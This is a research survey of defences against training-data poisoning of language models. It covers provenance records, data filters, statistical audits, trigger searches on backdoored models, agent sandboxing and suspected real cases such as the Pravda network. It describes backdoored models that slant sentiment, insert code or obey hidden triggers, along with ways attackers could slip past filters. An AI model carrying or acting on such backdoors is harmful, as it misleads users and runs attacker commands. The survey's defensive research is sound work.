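A provenance record shows who supplied each part of a dataset and what has happened to it since. OWASP recommends keeping these records in a bill of materials (a list of everything that went into the model), vetting the companies that sell data, and using version control to reveal tampering. The records don't depend on the content of the poisoned data, so they work equally well for attacks that steer sentiment and attacks that insert code.

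Records of who supplied the data are probably most useful for small datasets with few suppliers. Suppose an instruction tuning set contains 500 pairs that are slightly negative about porridge. Each pair looks harmless, but the records show that one contractor wrote 490 of them. The developer now has a reason to read them together and can also check the contractor's other work. An attacker with several accounts could avoid this. Version control wouldn't reveal the slant either, because it only shows changes made after the developer started keeping track, and these pairs were already slanted when they arrived.

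For web text, Hu and colleagues suggest favoring trusted sources and giving anonymous pages less weight. That should make their attack on agents harder, but nobody can vet every author in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

People who download a finished model know even less about its origins. Syros and colleagues point out that users can't inspect weights the way they inspect source code, and that there is no established procedure for certifying that a model has no backdoor. A digital signature can show who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the publisher trained it on.

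### Filtering before training

A filter can look for bad answers, unusual text or known security flaws. Yan and colleagues tested a filter for bad answers on their poisoned versions of Alpaca's instruction data. They reasoned that a poisoned answer also follows a hidden instruction, so it should fit the visible request less well. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 5 and discarded each pair of instruction and answer that scored below a threshold taken from earlier work on data quality.

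The filter kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 pairs. The table shows how much of the poison remained. The numbers of poisoned pairs are approximate because they are calculated from the size and poison rate of each filtered dataset.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs left, out of 520 | Poison rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 3 | 0.03% |
| Extra line of code | 6 | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, positive | 12 | 0.13% |
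| Joe Biden, negative | 14 | 0.15% |
| Abortion, negative | 64 | 0.70% |
| Abortion, positive | 83 | 0.90% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 106 | 1.14% |

In the first four cases, models trained on the filtered data behaved much like clean ones. The filter also weakened the two abortion-related attacks and the pro-Biden attack, but it was less successful against them.

For praise of Biden, filtering raised the poison rate from 1% to 1.14%, because the filter discarded clean pairs slightly more often than poisoned ones. If Yan and colleagues had deleted the same number of pairs at random, about 93 poisoned pairs would have remained, compared with the 106 the filter left. Any protection probably came from having fewer poisoned pairs, not from the filter's ability to recognise them.

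The filter tended to miss the attacks that reduced answer quality the least. Training on negative answers about OpenAI lowered the model's average quality rating on that topic by 2.6 points, while training on positive answers about Biden or abortion lowered it by only 0.7 points each. A clean model is usually positive about Biden anyway, so a favourable answer looks normal. For abortion, the helper model often ignored the instruction to be negative, so many of the 64 remaining pairs may be harmless.

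The success against code injection may not carry over to real attacks. Yan and colleagues used a conspicuous line unrelated to the request, which a rater could easily mark down. A weak encryption setting in an otherwise good program is less obvious. Scanners can search training files for such flaws, but the attacks on code assistants showed that an attacker can hide the flaw in comments or disguise it. An attacker could also run a quality rater in advance and submit only the pairs that score well.

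Filters for unusual text do badly when the poison is well written. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. The attacker poisoned 2% of the examples to make a model leak private data. The researchers set each detector to flag the most unusual 2%, but most configurations found no poisoned examples, which is no better than flagging 2% at random. The poisoned examples stayed on the dataset's subject and contained nothing offensive or garbled.

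Sentiment is easier to check when each example includes a text to compare it with. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a filter for summarisers that first finds the training examples with the most influence on the model, then flags those in which the summary reverses the article's sentiment. It flags only complete reversals, so a summary that is slightly too positive would pass. The method is also hard to apply to a chatbot's training data, because a request such as "How do I make porridge?" has no sentiment that the answer should match.

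Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that some sentiment poison survives data filtering, even when the defender knows how the attack works.

### How much does a filter have to catch?

Hu and colleagues argue that filters for pretraining data need to catch nearly all the poison, because an attack can survive on very little. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. If a filter caught 99.5% of them, this many would remain:

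500,000 × 0.5% = 2,500 documents

That equals the lowest dose tested. At that dose, the command still appeared within 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% at the full dose. Such a filter would therefore have prevented most of the harm without ending the attack, though these figures are imprecise because they come from single training runs.

False alarms matter less than misses if the developer deletes whatever the filter flags. Suppose a million documents include 1,000 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 990 poisoned documents and 9,990 clean ones. Losing 1% of the clean text does little harm in pretraining, but a person reviewing the flagged documents by hand would find that ten out of eleven were clean.

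Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can catch nearly all poisoned documents. Their most effective documents state the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, with no chat format for a filter to recognise, and a company name in a file path isn't rare enough to stand out. But all the documents contain a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address. A developer could count the addresses that appear in such commands and investigate any that are common but unfamiliar. This would be harder with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 500,000, and it wouldn't work for poisoning that steers sentiment.

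### Auditing the model with questions

Ordinary performance tests are a poor way to find a poisoned model. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. An auditor has to ask the model about the subject where the poisoned behaviour appears.

To look for sentiment steering, the auditor can put the same questions to the suspect model and a clean one and compare the shares of positive or negative answers. The usual formula for the number of questions *n* that each model must answer is:

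*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share for the clean model and *p*₂ the share for the poisoned one. The factor 7.85 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Poisoning raised Alpaca's share of positive answers about Biden from 82.5% to 93%, so the auditor needs:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.144 + 0.065) ÷ 0.105² ≈ 150 questions

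The same formula gives five for the negative attack on OpenAI, which raised the share from 6% to 72%. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, and a more cautious version gives eight. The results for all six attacks on Alpaca are below.

| Attack | Change in the share of such answers (percentage points) | Questions to each model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 66.0 | 5–8 |
| Joe Biden, negative | 44.5 | about 10 |
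| Abortion, positive | 37.5 | about 24 |
| Abortion, negative | 22.0 | about 50 |
| OpenAI, positive | 15.0 | about 62 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 10.5 | about 150 |

The filter couldn't distinguish praise of Biden from honest answers, but an audit that asks the model 150 questions would probably reveal the bias. A program could run the audit in a few minutes.

These numbers apply only if the auditor already knows the topic. With 1,000 possible topics and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about 50 unpoisoned topics would look suspicious. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor needs much stronger evidence for each topic, which roughly triples the number of questions. Detecting an effect as small as the one for praise of Biden would then take about 460 questions per topic. For 1,000 topics and two models, that is more than 900,000 answers, which is expensive but possible.

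Asking about a related topic is a poor substitute for asking about the targeted one. After the attack on OpenAI, an auditor would need about 450 questions about DeepMind to detect the small rise in negative answers, which is only a side effect of the attack.

The auditor also needs a nearly identical clean model for comparison. Before any poisoning, Alpaca was positive about OpenAI in 82.0% of its answers, while text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's training data, was positive in 91.5%. This 9.5-point difference between two clean models is nearly as large as the difference between clean and poisoned Alpaca on Biden. Using another company's model as the baseline could therefore produce a false alarm or hide a real attack. A developer can train a suitable clean model by leaving out the suspicious data, but an outside auditor usually can't.

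Auditing for a fixed line of code takes even fewer questions. The poisoned Alpaca added its line to 39.6% of Python programs, and a clean model never did. The chance of seeing the line at least once in six programs is:

1 − 0.604⁶ ≈ 95%

The auditor would still have to notice that the line doesn't belong there. Insecure choices are harder to spot because clean models also make them, so the auditor has to compare how often the suspect model and a clean model make them, as with sentiment.

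### A test that needs a list of names

Model spinning slants a summariser's output whenever a chosen name appears. The researchers who invented it also proposed a test to detect it. The defender needs a list of names that an attacker might have chosen, but doesn't need a clean model or have to know which slant the attacker wanted.

The defender inserts each name into a collection of test articles and has the suspect model summarise them with and without it. Another program converts every summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the distance between two lists measures how much the summary changed. Any name may change a summary slightly. The defender is looking for one that changes the summaries far more than the others do:

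anomaly index = (*d* − *M*) ÷ (1.4826 × *MAD*)

*d* is the average distance for one name, *M* is the median *d* across all the names, and *MAD* is the median absolute difference between *d* and *M*. Suppose inserting toast, muesli, yogurt, eggs and porridge changes the summaries by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.40. The median is 0.12 and the *MAD* is 0.01. Eggs score about 0.7 and porridge about 19. Any score above 2.24 counts as suspicious, so the defender would investigate porridge.

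In the researchers' trial, three summarisers had learned different slants for the name "Twitter". The list named 40 large American companies. The test identified the poisoned models and the targeted name. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the model had learned that the two companies are similar. A defender with an incomplete list might therefore still get a warning, though the small effect on DeepMind suggests that this won't always happen.

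The test needs more computation as the list grows, because the model must summarise the whole test collection again for each name. An attacker could also train the model to write similar summaries with and without the name, but this would weaken the slant. The trial was fairly easy, because there was one name to find among 40 and the attackers had controlled the training. It doesn't show whether the test would detect the weaker slant that poisoned data alone can cause.

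The method is better suited to detecting steered sentiment than inserted code. It could reveal that a certain company name changes the programs a model writes, but it can't detect a flaw that the model adds to every Python program, because there is no name to insert or remove.

### ToxScreen

In July 2026, Hughes and colleagues released *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 poisoned models for testing methods of detection. They started from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights and gave them one of four hidden behaviours:

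- fulfilling harmful requests
- labelling harmful requests as safe
- answering negatively on any subject
- answering negatively about one named person, Elon Musk

None of the four involves code. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

The simplest method that Hughes and colleagues tested worked best. They took about 24,000 random words and word fragments from the model's vocabulary, inserted each into about 150 requests, and ranked the words and fragments by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. They also tested three methods that adjust a string step by step to make the behaviour more likely. These never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which also work on unpoisoned models.

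With the simple method, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one severe failure, the trigger ranked 345th in a model trained to fulfil harmful requests, because hundreds of random strings worked better. Ranking first didn't always set the trigger clearly apart from random strings either. In one of the models that labelled requests, 97% of the random strings also produced the wrong label.

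Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. A real defender would have neither advantage. The search already requires 3.6 million answers per model (24,000 candidates × 150 answers each). If the trigger consisted of two words from the same list, the defender would have to try 576 million pairs.

A further measurement helped to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. It uses a quantity σ₁, which indicates how strongly small changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. The score for a candidate string *c* is:

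ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with *c* in the request ÷ σ₁ without it

Planted triggers mostly scored low, and jailbreaks mostly scored high. The researchers kept only strings that scored 0.80 or less, which removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the real triggers. But they give the cutoff as 0.70 when describing their method, so other researchers should check the result with a cutoff fixed in advance.

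The attack on a named person was more reliable and harder to find than the general sentiment attack, which used an inserted string as its trigger. At its strongest in each model, the attack on Musk produced negative answers about him in 55% to 100% of cases. The general attack reached 71% to 85% in four of the models, but only 5% and 8% in the other two. Musk himself is the trigger, so a defender would have to suspect him already, because searching random strings would not reveal it. The researchers' judge also relied on knowing the target, because it rated negativity towards Musk specifically.

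A backdoor can spread to related names, which might help a defender who guesses the trigger slightly wrong. One model learned to fulfil harmful requests when they contained various phrases for Joe Biden. It also fulfilled them when they contained phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. But in the sentiment attack on Alpaca, answers about Trump hardly changed, so a defender can't rely on the backdoor spreading.

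Hughes and colleagues noticed another possible warning sign. The poisoned models' average score on four general tests stayed within about 2.5 points of that of models given the same training without the poison. But on one of these tests, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the scores of models with steered sentiment differed by up to 10 points and were usually higher. The researchers suggest that defenders could monitor such shifts, but they measured the shifts against clean models, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

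They also tried to remove the backdoors by deleting parts of the models. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of the attack on refusals from 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Sentiment steering was harder to remove. Deleting half of the heads lowered its success rate from 46% to about 26%, but the MMLU score fell from 58% to 44%. With 90% deleted, the models did no better than guessing on MMLU, and the share of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%.

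### Checking the answers

A developer who can't find the poisoned data might try to correct its effects while the model is in use. Yan and colleagues tried adding an instruction to every request, telling the model to answer accurately and avoid bias. This had almost no effect on sentiment steering in Alpaca. It reduced code injection somewhat, but much less than filtering the training data did.

The same sentence worked better on a more capable model. After Yan and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the sentence lowered the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%. A clean model gave 0.5%, so the attack still accounted for most of the remaining slant. The sentence might work better still on newer models, which follow instructions better, but a model that has learned to give slanted answers may not identify them as biased.

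OWASP also recommends comparing a model's output with trusted sources. This can expose a false claim, such as that a worthless drug is a cure. It is less useful against an answer that contains only true statements but leaves out everything favourable. A company could instead monitor the average sentiment of thousands of answers on each topic, but it would need to know what a fair average is.

Code is easier to check because a scanner can examine each program without knowing whether the model is poisoned. Scanning also catches flaws unrelated to poisoning, so companies have good reason to scan generated code anyway. But scanners can miss disguised flaws. Human reviewers can judge whether a line makes sense in context, but they get tired and tend to trust code that works. In the small study of programmers who used a poisoned assistant, security experience made no noticeable difference.

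### Limiting what an agent can do

For agents that run commands, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check the agent's actions than to try to guarantee clean data. The attack still requires the agent to run the attacker's command, and a check at that point doesn't depend on finding the trigger. This matters most when the trigger is something like a company name in a file path, which nobody can remove from every request without making the agent less useful.

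Several measures can limit the harm a poisoned model does when it runs as an agent. A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises documents, for example, needs no internet access, and without it a poisoned model can't download the attacker's script or send files to a stranger. Developers can also restrict the agent to a list of approved commands, have a second program screen each command, or require a person to confirm risky ones.

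But the agent's task may require the same permissions that the attacker needs. An agent that installs software has to download files and run them, which is what Hu and colleagues' malicious command did. A list of approved websites would stop that command, but it would also block legitimate software from other sites. Asking a person to confirm each step works only as long as that person keeps reading the commands.

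Reading the agent's written reasoning can also help detect poisoning. The attack by Syros and colleagues hardly worked on unfamiliar tasks unless the model mentioned the trigger in its reasoning, but other attacks may work without any such mention.

Limiting a model's permissions also does little against insecure code. An agent in a perfect sandbox can still write a program with a hidden flaw, which becomes dangerous only when a company moves the program from the sandbox to its own servers. Nor do limits on permissions prevent steered sentiment, since a chatbot only needs to be able to answer in order to disparage porridge.

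## Has anyone done this to a deployed model?

To prove that somebody has poisoned a deployed model, an investigator has to establish three facts:

- somebody published or supplied text in order to influence a model
- that text entered the model's training data
- the model then behaved differently, in a way that neither web search nor its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) explains

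It is hard to tell from outside whether a deployed model has been poisoned. Suppose a chatbot starts to disparage porridge soon after hundreds of hostile pages about porridge appear on the web. It may have found those pages in a search, or its operator may have told it to promote muesli. If it still disparages porridge with search turned off and no system prompt, training is the more likely cause, but it could have learned the opinion from people who honestly dislike porridge. The best test would be to retrain the model without the suspect pages, but only the developer can do that, and outsiders usually don't know which pages were in the training data.

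As of October 2026, none of the public cases below meets all three conditions for sentiment steering or code injection in a large language model. That isn't strong evidence that nobody has tried, because an attacker would want to keep a successful attack secret.

### What could an outsider reach?

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get data into large public datasets. Most earlier researchers had assumed this was possible.

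Many image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, because storing the images would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Users have to download the images themselves, sometimes years after the dataset's release. By then some website owners have let their domain names expire, and whoever buys a name decides what its addresses return. Researchers priced the expired domains in several datasets and found that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each for less than $60 a year. They tested the effect on a private copy of a dataset with about 400 million images. Altering 1,000 of them made a model trained on that copy misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

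Wikipedia matters more for language models, whose developers train on periodic copies of it. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live site quickly, but if someone vandalises an article just before the copying program reaches it, the copy keeps the bad version permanently. Carlini and colleagues found the copying schedule predictable enough that an attacker could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison. They based these estimates on edit histories, without editing Wikipedia themselves, and they expect its limits on rapid editing to keep an attacker well below such rates. But an attacker who wants to steer one topic might need to poison only a few articles.

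The researchers also checked whether anyone had already used expired domains this way. In a dataset for which they had the original images, they found one domain that had a new owner and returned different pictures, but the owner was only showing advertisements. They inspected a sample of a few thousand from the larger dataset and found no suspicious domain. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had carried out a real attack on a web-scale dataset. Their checks covered images, so they can't rule out poisoned text.

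The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether an image has changed. Checking images against these hashes blocks the attack but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 2.9 million images still online in one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Carlini and colleagues also advised Wikipedia to copy articles in random order or to wait for moderators to review recent edits. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

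Neither remedy works well for Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare a web page with. An attacker also doesn't need to take over an old page, since anyone can publish a new one.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that repost articles from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, often in automatic translation. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites and estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The Project, a US group that studies disinformation, based this on ten randomly chosen sites, which published an average of 213.4 articles in 48 hours:

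213.4 × 97 × 182.5 ≈ 3.8 million

The estimate is rough, because the Serbian-language site alone supplied over half the articles in the sample. It may well be too low, since a site outside the sample, aimed at the United States, published 3,474 articles in two days. But the sites often carry the same text, so the number of different articles must be much smaller.

The American Sunlight Project argued that the network's main audience was probably machines. The sites have no search function, and their pages are badly formatted and scroll unreliably, so they seem poorly suited to human readers. The Project called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means deliberately placing propaganda where language models will absorb it. It also suggested that the network might be meant to saturate the web in general, or to make claims more believable by exposing people to them in many places. The bad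 design is weak evidence for any of these motives, because cheap automation could also produce it.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark is more direct evidence that someone had the idea of influencing AI this way. It doesn't establish what the network's operators intended, but it makes suspicion of them more reasonable.

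### Did the answers come from training or from search?

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and gave no real response in 18%. NewsGuard didn't publish results for individual chatbots, so outsiders can't compare those that search the web with those that don't.

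The age of the claims doesn't settle the question either. The claims dated from April 2022 to February 2025, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. The models could have learned the oldest ones in training, but the newest almost certainly appeared too late for that.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They criticised NewsGuard for not releasing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. For their own test, they wrote eight questions and took five from NewsGuard. Three of the eight concerned well-known claims that the mainstream press had debunked, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They put all 13 to four chatbots,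 with four repetitions in each of two cities:

13 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. In another count, 34 answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and four of those used the links to support a false claim. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found a similarly low rate, with chatbots naming the network as a source for two of 30 queries.

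Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to *data voids*, topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the five obscure ones. The researchers argue that if the network had groomed the models, Pravda links should have appeared for well-known claims too.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because poisoning would probably also work best in a data void, where little honest text would counteract it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but think this one doesn't, because the network copies pro-Russian material whether or not other media have covered the subject. An indiscriminate campaign could still have most of its effect on subjects that other media have barely covered.

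Links are also a poor test of whether a model learned a claim in training, since it could then repeat the claim without citing anything. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links. Google's Gemini never linked to Pravda, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. The study wasn't designed to determine whether those 14 answers came from training, other websites or wrong guesses on yes-or-no questions.

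Still, some evidence points to live search. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves describe the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. That switch looks like the result of blocking the sites from search results, which a company can do in a day. Removing something from a model's weights generally takes more training.

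### Why the audits disagree

The difference between 33% and 5% may be due more to the questions than to the chatbots. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, on ten false claims in French. The chatbot repeated one claim when asked neutrally, seven when the question assumed the claim was true, and nine when the user asked for help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues used only neutrally worded questions.

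The choice of topic matters just as much. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote questions about false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots mostly rejected the claims. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked for topics with little or no mainstream coverage. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and both did badly. A broader audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), covered false claims in the news without focusing on Pravda.

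| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | Ten chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 pro-Russian claims, some of them obscure | Four chatbots supported them in 5% of answers |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | 11 chatbots repeated them in more than 28% of answers |
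| NPR, August 2026 | 30 questions about recent state falsehoods | Chatbots debunked about three quarters |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Two models repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of answers |

None of these figures measures data poisoning. The false claims NPR used in its test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for most of them to be in the training data of the chatbots it tested in August. The Global Disinformation Index attributes its result to what the models retrieve. Auditors could learn more by repeating their questions with search turned off, and by comparing models trained before and after the Pravda network expanded.

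### Propaganda in the training archives

The closest evidence about training itself comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, for known propaganda and found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those pages are a tiny part of the archive, but they could be a large part of what it contains on some obscure claim.

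DFRLab then tried to find out whether Llama 3.1 405B, an open Meta model, had trained on such pages. The researchers gave the base version, which has no instruction tuning, the opening of a known article and checked whether it reproduced the rest. They couldn't test the Pravda network properly because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

The method did work for a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the first sentence, Llama completed the article almost word for word, and Common Crawl archived the page at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. But RT publishes for human readers, and there is no evidence that it wrote the article for language models. The result also doesn't show that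 Llama would present the article's claims as true when a user asks about Ukraine.

A page in the archive won't necessarily reach a model. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of that material. Meta may have filtered it out, although a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. Many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, load their articles through a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

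DFRLab concludes that somebody has already compromised the training data of language models, and cites the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model. But those documents only taught models to write gibberish after a trigger, whereas a false claim about Ukraine would have to outweigh honest reporting in the training data. There is evidence that Pravda's text was available to developers, but not that any of them trained on it or that it changed a model.

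The text could also reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources. A developer who blocked every Pravda domain would still train on a Wikipedia article that repeated one of Pravda's claims.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, a growing online movement wants to feed misleading or corrupted material to future models until they become less useful. The movement aims to damage models generally rather than to slant them on one topic or make them insert particular code. TechRadar writes that the models will "perhaps" become less reliable, so this is a possible effect, not a measured one.

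The protesters would probably find it hard to damage a model generally. They want models to fail at ordinary requests, without a rare trigger, so their text would have to outweigh trillions of tokens of normal writing. Developers also filter for quality, and badly corrupted text is the easiest kind to remove. Plausible falsehoods about obscure subjects would be more likely to pass the filters, but they would affect few users.

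Protesters would be well placed to prove an effect, because they know what they published and when. If they had invented a distinctive falsehood that appeared nowhere else, and a later model repeated it with search turned off, they would have good evidence for all three conditions.

### Real incidents that resemble poisoning

OWASP's entry on poisoning cites several incidents. The oldest involves Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and soon withdrew because users had got it to post abuse. The users acted deliberately, and Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations. But it was a much simpler system than today's models, and some of its worst messages just repeated what users had told it to say.

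Researchers at the security company Mithril Security altered a trained language model to spread false news and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name PoisonGPT. They did this as a demonstration of model poisoning, not a criminal attack.

The security company JFrog found malicious models on Hugging Face that targeted data scientists. JFrog called the danger a "silent backdoor", but here the term means ordinary malware. Some model files can contain code that runs when somebody loads them, regardless of what the model learned in training. OWASP treats this as a separate risk from data poisoning.

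For code, the scam addresses that Chen, Saba and colleagues found in generated programs are closer to a real case. The models had probably learned most of them in training, which largely meets the second and third conditions. The first is not met, because the scammers presumably built their sites to cheat visitors, not to influence a language model. The code is equally dangerous to a programmer who runs it, whatever the scammers intended, and an attacker who wanted to reach programmers through a model could start by publishing the same kind of page.
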